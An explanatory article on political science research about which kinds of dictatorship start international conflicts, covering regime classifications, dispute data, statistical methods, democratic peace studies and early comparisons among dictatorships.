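# Which kinds of dictatorship start wars: regime type and international aggression

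## Types of dictatorship and how researchers count who starts a conflict

Political scientists have long compared democracies with dictatorships to learn which states start wars. Since the early 2000s, a smaller group has compared dictatorships with one another. They ask whether a dictatorship's internal organization, especially whether anyone inside it can remove the ruler, affects how often it threatens or attacks other states. Rulers whom no domestic group can remove start more international conflicts, and civilian dictatorships with a collective leadership start about as few as democracies. It is much less certain that the same would hold for a state too strong for others to resist, because nearly all the evidence comes from states that faced resistance.

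Resisting another state's expansion through arms, alliances or sabotage is usually called external balancing. A state that controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, might face very little of it. The implications of history for such a state depend on how researchers classify dictatorships and how they decide who started a conflict, both of which are harder than they sound.

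### Geddes's three types

Most of this research builds on a classification by the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Geddes (1999) sorted 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries by who controls access to office and who influences policy. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule. Examples are Argentina from 1976 to 1983 and Brazil from 1964 to 1985, where senior officers picked each president under agreed rules. In a party regime, one party dominates both office and policy, as the Institutional Revolutionary Party did in Mexico and the Revolutionary Party did in Tanzania. In a personalist dictatorship, getting and keeping office depends mostly on the discretion of one man, such as Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic or Idi Amin in Uganda. Both were military officers, but the officer corps could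 not overrule them.

Formal institutions are a poor guide to these types. Juan Perón founded a party in Argentina, but Geddes counts his government as personalist because he kept a near monopoly over policy and appointments. A regime can also change type after seizing power. The Chilean officers who took over in 1973 chose Augusto Pinochet to lead what they intended as a collegial junta, partly because he seemed wooden and respectful of rules. Pinochet instead concentrated power in his own hands, but the army kept some autonomy, so Geddes puts Chile in an intermediate category.

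Frantz and Ezrow (2011) argue in *The Politics of Dictatorship* that the type of dictatorship affects what a ruler can get away with because it affects whether the people around him belong to a common institution, which helps them act together, and whether they control armed force. Officers in a junta have both advantages. In 1981, members of the Argentine junta overthrew their own president, Roberto Viola, after he opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. Senior party officials can coordinate through the party but do not command troops. A personalist ruler picks his inner circle himself, and its members compete for his favour, so they usually have neither advantage.

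*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) extended the classification to 280 regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and added monarchies and some rarer forms. The share of personalist dictatorships rose throughout the period, until they rivalled party regimes as the most common kind. The labels seem to reflect real differences in rulers' positions. Among dictators who lost power, 69% of personalist rulers went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37% of the leaders of party regimes.

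How a dictatorship is classified depends heavily on the coding rules. Coders for Geddes and colleagues answered factual questions, such as who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. A rival data set by José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland uses a simpler rule: a dictatorship is military if the dictator wears or ever wore a uniform. That rule is easier to replicate, but it puts Idi Amin in the same category as the Brazilian generals, whose colleagues could and did replace them. It therefore hides whether a dictator's colleagues can replace him, which is the difference that matters for studying who starts conflicts.

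### Weeks's two-by-two scheme, and the problem of Stalin and Mao

Geddes designed her three types to explain how dictatorships fall. The political scientist Jessica Weeks wanted to explain how they behave abroad, but the three types don't separate whether anyone can restrain the ruler from whether the people in charge are soldiers or civilians. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) therefore scored dictatorships on each question separately, which produced four types, shown here with cases that fit each.

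| | Civilian rule | Military rule |
|---|---|---|
| **An elite can remove the leader** | Machine: China after Mao, the Soviet Union after Stalin | Junta: Argentina 1976–1983, Brazil 1964–1985 |
| **No group can reliably remove the leader** | Boss: Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China | Strongman: Idi Amin's Uganda, Jean-Bédel Bokassa's Central African Republic |

The leader of a machine or a junta has a domestic audience, meaning people at home who can punish him for a foreign policy decision. These are party officials in a machine and military officers in a junta. Bosses and strongmen are both personalist dictators and have no effective audience of this kind. Bosses rule through civilians, and strongmen rule through soldiers.

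The Soviet Union and China show how much a country's classification can depend on the scheme. Geddes classifies both as party regimes for their whole existence, including the years of Stalin and Mao, whom Weeks counts as bosses. Geddes's choice follows from her definitions. She defines a regime as a set of rules about who can lead and who influences policy, so it can outlast several leaders. To count as a party regime, the party must have some power over the leader "at least part of the time", which the Soviet party showed when it removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Where a regime changed character over the years, Geddes classified it by the later and usually more stable period.

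For the study of how regimes end, this is reasonable enough. For the study of war it has an awkward effect. Mao sent troops into Korea in 1950 and fought India in 1962. Under Geddes's coding both decisions add to the record of party regimes and make them look more aggressive. Under Weeks's they add to the record of bosses, and the machines are left with only what happened after Mao's death. Two researchers could agree on every fact about Chinese foreign policy and still report different results for "party" dictatorships. (Later researchers have tried to get around such boundary problems by measuring personalism on a continuous scale.)

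### Disputes, wars and initiators

Wars between states are too rare for detailed comparisons among kinds of dictatorship. Most studies therefore count militarized interstate disputes, which the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* records from 1816 to 2014. In a dispute, one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another state's government, forces, property or territory. Coders grade each dispute by its most hostile action: a threat, a display such as a mobilization, a use of force such as a blockade or a border clash, or war.

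The threshold for counting an incident as a dispute is low. In February 1994, Hungary put its border guards on alert because it feared Yugoslavia would retaliate for expected Western bombing. Yugoslavia did nothing, but the data still include the episode as a dispute. The usual threshold for a war is 1,000 battle deaths, and most disputes never come near it. So a finding that one kind of regime starts more disputes may reflect only more threats and border incidents, and separate evidence is needed to show that the same regimes start more wars.

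The "initiator" of a conflict is the state that first threatened or used force, whatever came before. If one government secretly pays rebels in a neighbouring country for years, and the neighbour finally shells the rebels' camps across the border, researchers code the neighbour as the initiator. Being the initiator doesn't mean that a state was to blame, wanted to change the status quo or made the conflict unavoidable, although some researchers also require the initiator to be the side seeking change.

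It is sometimes unclear which state moved first. Gibler and Miller (2023), who built an alternative to the Correlates of War data, list the state that took the first militarized action as "Side A", and many studies treat Side A as the initiator. When a confrontation began with a clash, Gibler and Miller list the state with the lower country code as Side A. The codes are ordered by region and start with the United States at 2, so this arbitrary rule makes some states more likely than others to be listed as Side A. The United States would be Side A in any conflict with American forces that began with a clash. A careful study has to drop such cases or check that they do not drive its result.

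Gibler and Miller built their version because they found what they call an overwhelming number of errors in the original. The Correlates of War Project has also made repeated corrections. One update in 2007 changed 74 disputes after scholars queried nearly 150. Random errors would mostly make differences between regimes harder to see. Errors that vary with how open a country is to journalists and historians would be more worrying, because openness is related to regime type.

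### One row for each pair of states in each year

To compare regimes, researchers need to count the occasions when a state could have started a dispute and did not. The standard unit for this is the directed dyad-year, which records how state A behaved towards state B in one year. Iraq's behaviour towards Iran in 1980 and Iran's towards Iraq that year are separate rows in the data. Each row shows whether A started a dispute with B, along with A's regime type and facts about the pair, such as their relative power and distance apart. The main advantage of this design is that researchers can use the facts about each pair to account for differences in circumstances, since a dictator with weak and hostile neighbours has more occasion to fight than one on a remote island.

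Conflicts are very rare in data of this form. The Correlates of War Project counts about 300 disputes from 1993 to 2001, which break down into just over 500 disputing pairs, or some 55 a year. The world then had about 190 states, and so about 190 × 189 = 35,910 directed pairs each year. That works out at roughly one dispute for every 650 rows. (For years before 1993 the pairs themselves are less certain. Coders had not systematically recorded who acted against whom within each dispute, so a researcher must either assume that all states on opposite sides fought each other or go back to the historical sources.)

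The number of rows can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Nine years of data produce over 300,000 rows, but Saddam Hussein's Iraq alone accounts for 189 a year, all with the same ruler and regime type. Researchers widen their margins of error to allow for this repetition, but the evidence about dictatorships still comes from a few hundred regimes at most, and far fewer of those fought often.

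Other designs do not always give the same results, so the ranking of regimes can depend on which one is used. *Checks and Balances*, an online teaching chapter, takes Weeks's regime types but uses one row for each leader in each year from 1945 to 1999, rather than pairs of states. In the raw rates, bosses and strongmen start the most disputes, democracies are among the lowest, and machines and juntas fall in between. The chapter then adds an estimate of each leader's personal willingness to use force. More willing leaders were clearly more likely to start disputes in machines and boss regimes, but willingness made little difference in juntas and strongman regimes. This does not fit Weeks's argument, which expects machines to hold such leaders back. The chapter's simple model allows for the time since a state's last dispute but not for power or neighbours, and the chapter warns that an analysis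 of directed pairs might give different results.

### Reading an odds ratio

Since the outcome in each row is yes or no, researchers usually fit a logit model. If $p$ is the probability that A starts a dispute with B in a given year, the model has the form

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = a + b\,x + \dots$$

where $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a dispute and $x$ is, say, 1 if A is a personalist dictatorship and 0 if it is a democracy. The coefficient $b$ is hard to interpret as it stands. Raising $e$ to the power $b$ turns it into an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when $x$ goes from 0 to 1.

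In an invented example where $b$ is 0.69, a personalist dictatorship has about twice a democracy's odds of starting a dispute, since $e^{0.69}$ is about 2. If a democracy has a 0.2% chance of starting one with a given state in a given year, an otherwise similar personalist dictatorship has a chance of just under 0.4%. Doubling the odds of an event this rare almost doubles its probability, whereas doubling the odds of an event with a 50% chance raises its probability only to 67%. Each state has 189 possible targets, so over five years the democracy would start about two disputes and the dictatorship nearly four.

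A coefficient of zero gives an odds ratio of 1, which means no difference from the baseline group, and a negative coefficient gives a ratio below 1. The researcher chooses the baseline, which is usually democracies. A claim that some kind of dictatorship is "no more aggressive" than democracies often rests on a coefficient that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the margin of error is wide, there could still be a sizeable difference.

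The dots in the formula stand for controls, which are other measured characteristics that might explain the result. For example, if personalist dictators happen to govern states with many neighbours, a control for shared borders lets the researcher compare those states with others that have a similar number of neighbours. But controls only account for what someone has measured. A long-standing feud or a tradition of military rule may make both a personalist dictatorship and a war more likely, and no standard variable measures either well.

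Fixed effects deal with part of this problem. The researcher gives each state, or each pair of states, its own baseline, so the estimate comes only from changes within that state or pair over time. Anything that stays constant, such as geography or an old rivalry, drops out. Fixed effects for years do the same for shocks that hit every state at once. But the method discards a lot of information. Pairs that never had a dispute fall out of a logit model with fixed effects for pairs, and a state that never changes its regime type provides no direct evidence about the effect of regime type. The coding of Stalin therefore affects whether the model can use the contrast between Soviet behaviour under him and after his death in 1953. It can under Weeks's scheme, where a boss regime became a machine, but not under Geddes's, where the Soviet Union was a party regime throughout.

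## Democratic peace research before 2000, and where its findings stand

The idea behind comparing democracies with dictatorships goes back to Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant argued that when a government needs its citizens' consent to go to war, they will be very reluctant to give it, because they will have to fight the war, pay for it and live with the debts afterwards. He thought a ruler who treats the state as his property can go to war for trivial reasons, because he gives up nothing, not even his banquets and hunting parties.

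This argument can apply to dictatorships too, because the people who bear the burdens of war don't have to be voters. Party officials or military officers who would suffer from a lost war, and whose consent the ruler needs, are in much the same position as the citizens Kant described. But the researchers who took up Kant's argument two centuries later were interested in democracies, and for a long time they treated dictatorships simply as the states that weren't democracies.

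### From Kant to dyad-years

The political scientist Michael Doyle revived Kant's argument in 1983. He went through the wars of the previous two centuries and found no clear case of war between established liberal states, although liberal states had often fought illiberal ones. Melvin Small and David Singer had noticed the pattern in 1976 but thought it was probably spurious.

Ray (1998) pointed out in *Does Democracy Cause Peace* that three claims are easily confused. The first is that democracies are peaceful towards each other (the dyadic form of the democratic peace), the second is that they are less warlike towards everyone (the monadic form), and the third is that a world with more democracies has fewer wars. Kant's argument that citizens hesitate to start wars they would have to fight seems to imply the monadic form, since it applies whoever the enemy is, but the evidence is much better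 for the dyadic form.

One of the best-known tests covers the Cold War. Maoz and Russett (1993), in *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986*, examined pairs of states that bordered each other or included a major power, since a pair like Bolivia and Nepal had little to fight about. This left 36,162 dyad-years, of which 714 had a militarized dispute. The more democratic both states were, the less likely a dispute was, even after Maoz and Russett controlled for wealth, economic growth, alliances, borders and relative power. Democracies had only 15 disputes with one another in the whole period, and no wars. Yet they were about as prone to conflict overall as other states. (In a second data set, of international crises, the effect was clear only when Maoz and Russett treated democracy as a yes-or-no matter rather than a scale.)

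Their measure of democracy illustrates how dictatorships ended up in one group. For each government they calculated

$$\text{REG} = \text{PCON} \times (\text{DEM} - \text{AUT})$$

where DEM and AUT are scores from 0 to 10 for democratic and autocratic features, and PCON is a score from 0 to 10 for the concentration of power. The result runs from −100 to +100. In the yes-or-no version, a government at +30 or above is a democracy and any other government is not. Stalin, the Politburo that followed him and the Argentine junta all count as the same thing.

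Maoz and Russett had the data to test whether constrained dictators started fewer disputes than unconstrained ones, but they did not do so. They built a separate scale of constraints on leaders, which included how far one man ruled alone. Jordan under King Hussein scored fairly high on it in the 1950s, and France under Charles de Gaulle scored low. But they combined the scores of both states in each pair, because they wanted to explain peace between democracies.

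### Norms or institutions

A good explanation has to account for both why democracies rarely fight each other and why they fight dictatorships about as readily as other states do. Maoz and Russett considered two possible explanations.

According to the normative explanation, politicians in a democracy get used to compromise and to letting the loser try again, and they carry these habits into foreign policy. They act with the same moderation toward other democracies, but abandon it against a dictator who might exploit it. According to the institutional explanation, it is hard to take a democracy to war because its leader must first win over the public, the legislature and powerful interest groups. In a dispute between two democracies, this takes time on both sides, which gives diplomats a chance to settle the matter. When the opponent is a dictator who can mobilize quickly, the democratic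 government faces an emergency and can rally support fast.

To decide between the two explanations, Maoz and Russett looked at pairs of states for which the explanations led to different predictions. When they measured norms by political executions, pairs with weak democratic norms but strong constraints on leaders had disputes in 5.71% of dyad-years, compared with 2.27% for pairs with strong norms but weak constraints. The gap was smaller, but in the same direction, when they measured norms by the age of the regime or the level of domestic conflict.

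This favours norms only slightly, because executions measure repression at least as directly as they measure a habit of compromise, and a long-lived regime has old institutions as well as old norms. The constraints were also more strongly associated with avoiding war than with avoiding lesser disputes. Maoz and Russett suggest that leaders may feel free to make threats when they know the other side can't easily escalate. If the same is true of dictatorships, studies that count disputes could miss some of the effect of an elite that restrains its leader.

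### Are democracies more peaceful in general?

The monadic form has had defenders since the 1980s, most prominently the political scientist Rudolph Rummel. Quackenbush and Rudy (2006), in *Evaluating the Monadic Democratic Peace*, tested it on data from 1816 to 2001 and found almost no support. In one of their models, two fully democratic states had a 0.35% chance of a dispute in a given year, about the same as the 0.32% chance for two fully autocratic states. For one of each, the chance was 1.08%. On these figures, the risk of a dispute depends on how different the two governments are.

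They also looked at who started the disputes, this time dividing states only into democracies and non-democracies. When a democracy faced a non-democracy, each was more likely to start a dispute than a non-democracy facing another non-democracy. The democracy was 32% more likely to do so, and the non-democracy was 80% more likely.

Rummel replied to this kind of evidence that democracies fight less severe wars because their citizens turn against the bloodshed. Quackenbush and Rudy estimated that democracies lost an average of about 6,000 soldiers per war, against about 22,000 for other states, although this difference just missed statistical significance. But democracies killed about 52,000 enemy soldiers on average, compared with 11,000 for other states, which suggests that their lower losses reflect skill at war more than an aversion to it.

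*Toward a Social-Democratic Peace?* makes a better point for the monadic side, noting that autocracies started the bloodiest interstate wars of the twentieth century, including both world wars, the Korean War and the Iran-Iraq War. These are only a few cases, though, and the autocracies differed greatly. In those that went to war in 1914, emperors, ministers and general staffs argued with one another, whereas nobody in Baghdad could safely argue with Saddam Hussein in 1980.

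### Wars during incomplete democratization

States moving toward democracy do not seem to share whatever protection mature democracy provides against war. Mansfield and Snyder (2002), in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*, studied states' external wars, including colonial ones, from 1816 to 1992. They sorted governments into autocracies, democracies and a mixed group in between, and looked for changes over five-year periods. The dangerous change was from autocracy to the mixed group, which they call an incomplete democratic transition.

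The danger depended heavily on the strength of central authority, which they scored from 0 to 10. After an incomplete transition, an otherwise ordinary state had an 11.3% chance of entering a war in a given year if it scored 2, and a 1.0% chance if it scored 7. For transitions that ended in full democracy, the estimates ranged from 1.8% to 3.2%.

In Mansfield and Snyder's explanation, generals, landowners and other threatened elites still have power in such states but now need popular support. Nationalism wins them support without making them accountable, and rivals then try to appear even more nationalist. A domestic audience can therefore push a leader into war as well as restrain him. Chile, for example, gave all male property owners the vote in 1874. When Bolivia raised taxes on Chilean nitrate companies a few years later, President Aníbal Pinto wanted to avoid a war. But opposition parties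 needed an issue for the coming elections, mining interests planted pro-war stories in the press, and Pinto declared war in 1879 to stay in office.

Mansfield and Snyder's results were less consistent when they examined which states started interstate wars. They found a clear effect of incomplete transitions only when they measured regime change over seven to ten years, and the strength of central authority no longer made a difference.

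One of their secondary results is weak evidence against the view that unchecked rulers are more warlike. Their index of central authority rises when the chief executive faces few constraints and does not depend on a cabinet or junta, but among states without a recent transition, higher scores were not associated with more wars. The evidence is weak because the index also rises when a state has orderly rules for succession and political participation, and because the analysis counted every war a state entered, whoever started it.

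### Selectorate theory

*An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) gave the institutional argument its most precise form. The argument depends on the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a potential say in choosing the leader, such as all voters in a democracy or all party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

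A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and jobs, which only they receive, or with public goods, such as security, which benefit everyone. When W is small, private goods are a cheap way to buy loyalty because the leader has few people to pay. If W is also small relative to S, these people are even more loyal, because a rival they help into power can replace them with almost anyone from the selectorate.

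Suppose a dictator and a democrat each have $100 million to hand out and a selectorate of 1 million people. The dictator needs 1,000 supporters and the democrat needs about 500,000. A rival to either leader would need a coalition of the same size and could draw it from anyone in the selectorate.

| | Dictatorship | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Winning coalition (W) | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Private reward per supporter | $100,000 | $200 |
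| Chance of a place in the rival's coalition (W/S) | 0.1% | 50% |
| Expected reward after switching to the rival | $100 | $100 |
| Expected loss from switching | $99,900 | $100 |

Now suppose both states are at war. Either leader could raise the chance of victory from 50% to 70% by spending half the money on the army, and victory is worth $1,000 to each person in the country. The higher chance of victory is worth $200 to each supporter. It costs a supporter $100 in the democracy and $50,000 in the dictatorship, so the democrat spends the money on the war, while the dictator keeps paying his supporters.

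Defeat also threatens the democrat more than the dictator. If it persuades people that a rival's better government would be worth $1,000 to each of them, the democrat's supporters gain more than they lose by switching. The dictator's supporters would still give up $99,900, so they stay. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win, whereas dictators can more safely gamble. Two democracies would both fight hard, so neither can be confident of winning and both have reason to negotiate. A democracy can still expect to beat a weak opponent, so the theory is compatible with the colonial wars that democracies fought.

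Unlike most earlier work, selectorate theory gives a reason to expect differences among dictatorships, because W and S vary among them too. If the dictator in the example needed 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of only 2,000 officers, each supporter would have an even chance of a place under the next ruler, so switching would cost $50,000 on average instead of $99,900. A junta should therefore hold its leader to account more than a one-party state with a few powerful officials and millions of party members. This prediction conflicts with Weeks's scheme, in which the officials of a machine can punish their leader just as a junta's officers can.

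The theory also largely leaves out the spoils of a successful war. Fearon (2013), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, modelled democracies that could profit from conquest, as colonial powers did. Their citizens share the gains among more people than an autocrat does, which makes war less attractive. But they also have less to lose from defeat, since they would face higher taxes, whereas an autocrat would lose office. Such democracies may fight each other more or less than they fight autocracies, depending on the costs of war and people's attitudes to risk.

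If fear of losing office restrains leaders, those who cannot run again should be less restrained. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi argue on this basis in *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* that democracies with term limits should be more prone to conflict. Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues, in *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict*, emphasize opponents who could take over. In data since the Second World War, they found that political competition did more than mass participation or formal constraints to keep states from attacking democracies. This could weaken the case that a politburo restrains its leader, if its members have a formal vote but no organized alternative to him.

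### Socialist states and oligarchies

A few researchers in the 1990s looked for peace outside democracies. Oren and Hays (1997) summed up their conclusion in their title, *Democracies may rarely fight one another, but developed socialist states rarely fight at all*. Most of the socialist states they described were party regimes, and several were machines in Weeks's sense. But the sample was small, and most of the states belonged to a single alliance under Soviet control. Their governments had limited freedom to start wars of their own, so the pattern may reflect Soviet power more than socialist institutions.

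In *Never at War* (1998), the historian Spencer Weart argued that established democracies had not fought each other since ancient Greece, and that oligarchic republics, where only a minority of men had political rights, had rarely fought each other either. Wars between an oligarchy and a democracy were common. This resembles the pattern in Quackenbush and Rudy's figures, where the mixed pairs were the dangerous ones. Weart's evidence depends on judgement about how to classify cases. No ancient city had anything like universal suffrage, so, as Peace Magazine's *Democracies Don't Fight Democracies* explains, research on earlier centuries has to use a looser definition of democracy, which leaves more room to argue over whether a city that went to war was a democracy.

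Neither exception much changed how most researchers coded dictatorships, but both suggested that collective rule, as well as elections, might be linked to peace.

### Objections to the democratic peace and later tests

Critics argued early on that the absence of wars between democracies might be luck, since wars are rare and democracies were too until recently. This objection is fair for wars but much less convincing for disputes. Maoz and Russett's data include at least 3,837 dyad-years in which both states were democracies. At the average rate for all pairs in the data, these would have produced about 75 dyad-years with a dispute, but democracies had only 15 disputes with each other.

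Another objection is that common interests, above all a common enemy, kept democracies at peace with each other during the Cold War. Controlling for alliances helps only up to a point, because it is unclear whether the shared interests or democracy came first. Chiba and Gartzke (2021) explain in *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning* that if shared interests make states both democratic and peaceful, researchers must control for them. But if democracy gives states shared interests, controlling for them removes part of the effect being measured. Researchers who see the effect of democracy disappear in the same regression can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the democratic peace has disappeared too. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett (2013), in *The Democratic Peace*, reanalysed several challenges and found that the democratic peace held up. They also found that peace between democracies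 had become stronger as democracies became more common after 1816.

An unmeasured factor could still explain the democratic peace. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated how strong it would have to be, using reasoning familiar from the debate about smoking. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and a gene is the actual cause, then the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Imai and Lo found that the unmeasured factor would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. This rules out anything present in more than about 2% of the other pairs, since the ratio would fall short of 47 even if every pair of democracies had it. Alliances, for example, are too common among other pairs to explain the peace.

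Imai and Lo's calculation covers common causes of democracy and peace, but it does not rule out that peace comes first, for instance because settled borders allow democracy to develop. Chiba and Gartzke tried to address both problems with data on neighbouring states from 1960 to 2010. They argue that low fertility makes countries more democratic but does not directly affect whether they fight, so the differences in democracy that result from fertility can serve as a natural experiment. With this method, joint democracy no longer reduced conflict, and democracies appeared more likely than other states to attack democracies.

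This result depends on the assumption that fertility affects conflict only through regime type. Chiba and Gartzke offer several checks in support of that assumption. But fertility also affects how many young men a country has, and it is closely tied to wealth and the status of women, any of which might affect war independently of regime type. Their study is a reason to be less sure that democracy causes the peace, but it does not disprove the correlation, which they accept.

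As of 2026, few researchers doubt that democracies have rarely fought each other, but many still disagree about why. The evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general is still weak.

### Why democracies attack dictators

In *Why Democracies Fight Dictators* (2025), the political scientist Madison Schramm asks why democracies attack dictatorships if something about democracy prevents wars between democracies. Schramm ran statistical tests on disputes, crises and wars. According to Dan Reiter's summary of the results, liberal democracies are particularly likely to start conflicts with personalist dictatorships, compared with all other pairs of states.

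Schramm's explanation is psychological. People find it easier to blame an individual than a committee, and a personalist dictator is an obvious person to blame. Leaders who think of themselves as liberal democrats also tend to see such a dictator as another Hitler. In an interview with Macdonald (*A new book asks*, 2025), Schramm stressed anger over fear, because fear makes people cautious and anger makes them more willing to take risks. Schramm's main cases are the Suez crisis of 1956, when British and American leaders fixated on the character of Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser, and the Gulf War of 1991.

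The cases don't fit perfectly. At Suez, Britain attacked Egypt but the American government opposed it, so hostility to a dictator was not enough to produce a war. In the Gulf War, a democracy can count as the initiator against Iraq even though Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait began the crisis.

According to Macdonald, personalist regimes are not especially likely to attack democracies. They could still start more conflicts overall if they mostly attack neighbours that are not democracies. But given Schramm's finding, researchers cannot judge how aggressive personalist dictators are by how often they end up in conflicts, because some of those conflicts reflect democracies' readiness to attack them.

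## First comparisons among dictatorships, 2002 to 2010

If democracies rarely fight each other, dictatorships of the same kind might also avoid fighting each other. Similar governments may read each other's threats more accurately, or have less to quarrel about. Similarity would then explain peace between democracies better than elections do. Quackenbush and Rudy's figures fit this idea, since mixed pairs had the most disputes. But researchers could not test it properly while they treated all dictatorships as one group.

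*Dictatorial Peace?* (Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry 2002) used Geddes's three types of dictatorship to compare how personalist, military and party regimes behaved after the Second World War. The data did not yet include monarchies such as Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

### The dictatorial peace

Peceny and colleagues found no wars since 1945 between two personalist dictatorships or between two military regimes. But these pairs were no less likely than mixed pairs to have militarized interstate disputes. Party regimes had fought wars against each other, as China and Vietnam did in 1979, but with statistical controls, pairs of party regimes had fewer disputes than mixed pairs. Peceny and colleagues concluded that there was no clear dictatorial peace to match the democratic one.

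The absence of wars sounds impressive, but it means little if chance alone would have produced hardly any. A rough estimate is possible. The Correlates of War Project lists about 30 interstate wars between 1945 and the early 1990s. Suppose that personalist dictators governed a fifth of the world's states in that period, and that wars broke out between states at random. One pair in 25 would then consist of two personalist dictatorships (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so 30 wars would include an average of 1.2 between such pairs. The chance of seeing none at all is $e^{-1.2}$, or about 30%. The same calculation for military regimes and democracies, again with assumed shares, gives the following:

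| Both states are | Assumed share of states | Wars expected by chance | Chance of no wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalist dictatorships | 20% | 1.2 | 30% |
| Military regimes | 10% | 0.3 | 74% |
| Democracies | 30% | 2.7 | 7% |

So the absence of wars between military regimes proves almost nothing, and their absence between personalist dictatorships proves only a little more. The calculation is crude, partly because it treats every war as a fight between two states and ignores geography. Most wars are between neighbours, and personalist dictatorships were often next to each other, especially in Africa. If this proximity raised the expected number of wars between them to three, the chance of none would fall to 5%. But many of these regimes were poor and had armies that could barely operate across a border, which would lower the expected number.

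Wars alone don't make an overwhelming case for the democratic peace either, but democracies also have unusually few disputes with each other, which isn't true of two personalist or two military dictatorships.

The count of zero also depends on how a few conflicts and regimes are classified. In 1987, Hissène Habré's Chad drove Muammar Gaddafi's army out of most of northern Chad and raided an air base inside Libya. Thousands of Libyan soldiers died. Both rulers look personalist on Geddes's definition, and the Correlates of War Project now lists the fighting as an interstate war. If it counts, personalist dictators fought one war against each other, about as many as chance would produce. When El Salvador and Honduras fought a war in 1969, both presidents were military officers. The claim that no two military regimes have fought therefore holds only if at least one of these two governments falls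 outside Geddes's pure military type.

Most personalist dictators didn't fight each other after 1945, but probably not because they were alike. Earlier history fits that explanation even less well. The small republics of Central America fought four interstate wars between 1876 and 1907, mostly under presidents who ruled through personal followings. Justo Rufino Barrios, who had governed Guatemala for over a decade, died in 1885 while invading El Salvador, whose president, Rafael Zaldívar, had been in power for nine years.

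### Who challenges whom

Peceny and colleagues also found that disputes were especially common between democracies and personalist dictatorships. They thought democracies usually started them, because personalist dictators make weak opponents. Such a ruler has more to fear from his own army than from most foreign ones, so he promotes officers for loyalty, moves them before they can build a following and sets up rival forces to watch them. This protects him from coups but leaves him with an army that fights badly.

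Their data could not settle the matter because they recorded only whether a pair of states had a dispute in a given year, not who started it. Reiter and Stam (2003), in *Identifying the Culprit*, repeated the analysis with directed dyad-years, which show which side started each dispute. They confirmed that the pairs were prone to disputes and found that personalist dictatorships were more likely to challenge democracies, but democracies were not especially likely to challenge them.

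Reiter and Stam found the same imbalance for military and party regimes, so their result is better evidence of how democracies differ from dictatorships than of how dictatorships differ from one another. It is also consistent with Quackenbush and Rudy's later estimate that, when a democracy faces a non-democracy, the non-democracy is more likely to move first.

Personalist dictators start disputes with democracies even though their armies are bad and democracies tend to win their wars. By Reiter and Stam's count, no personalist dictatorship won a war between 1946 and 1992. They argue that such a ruler usually doesn't want a war. He uses a border raid or a naval incident to press for a concession, hoping that a democratic government will decide the confrontation is not worth continuing. If he misjudges, nobody at home can easily punish him. If they are right, personalist dictators should start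 many small disputes and lose the few that grow into wars, so a count of disputes would make them look more dangerous than a count of wars started on purpose.

The finding is hard to reconcile with Schramm's more recent finding that liberal democracies are particularly likely to start conflicts with personalist dictatorships. The studies may disagree partly because Schramm looked at crises and wars as well as disputes. If a dictator's patrol boat fires on a democracy's ship and the democracy bombs his capital a week later, the dictator started the dispute, but many people would say that the democracy started the war. Schramm also singled out liberal democracies, whose leaders may react to dictators differently from other elected leaders.

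### Party regimes and personalist dictators

In their reply, *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists*, Peceny and Beer (2003) accepted that researchers needed directed data. They used Reiter's data to look at disputes between party regimes and personalist dictatorships. Compared with other pairs, party regimes were significantly less likely to start disputes with personalist dictatorships, while personalist dictatorships were somewhat more likely to start disputes with party regimes.

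The comparison includes no democracies, so their readiness to attack personalist dictators cannot explain the result. Border, distance and shared history are the same for both states in a pair, so they cannot explain why one side moves first more often. Differences in power might, but they should mostly make party regimes more likely to move first, because those regimes included the Soviet Union and China, which could reach many more targets than most personalist rulers.

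Idi Amin's invasion of Tanzania, a party regime, is a well-known example of the pattern. In October 1978 his troops occupied the land north of the Kagera River. Tanzania's army pushed them back, then took Kampala and drove Amin into exile. Uganda is the initiator in the data, although Tanzania overthrew the Ugandan government.

Because one pairing is a narrow base for a general claim, Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, looked at who started disputes in every combination of Geddes's types, including mixed regimes, such as Pinochet's Chile, that fit none of the pure types. Party regimes were significantly less likely to start disputes with many of the other types, and other dictatorships were less likely to start disputes with them. Personalist dictatorships were more likely both to start disputes and to be the target of them.

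Three pure types of dictatorship can combine in four ways, which makes seven types and 49 directed pairings if each type is counted separately. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of the 49 would look significant even if regime type had no effect. The overall pattern is therefore better evidence than any single pairing.

Personalist dictators are also frequent targets, a finding that is harder to interpret. Other states may see them as weak, or they may provoke their neighbours into striking first. Personalist dictatorships may also tend to arise in dangerous places. A ruler with a hostile neighbour and a disputed border will start more disputes and face more of them, whatever his government is like. Controls for distance and relative power account for only some of these differences in circumstances.

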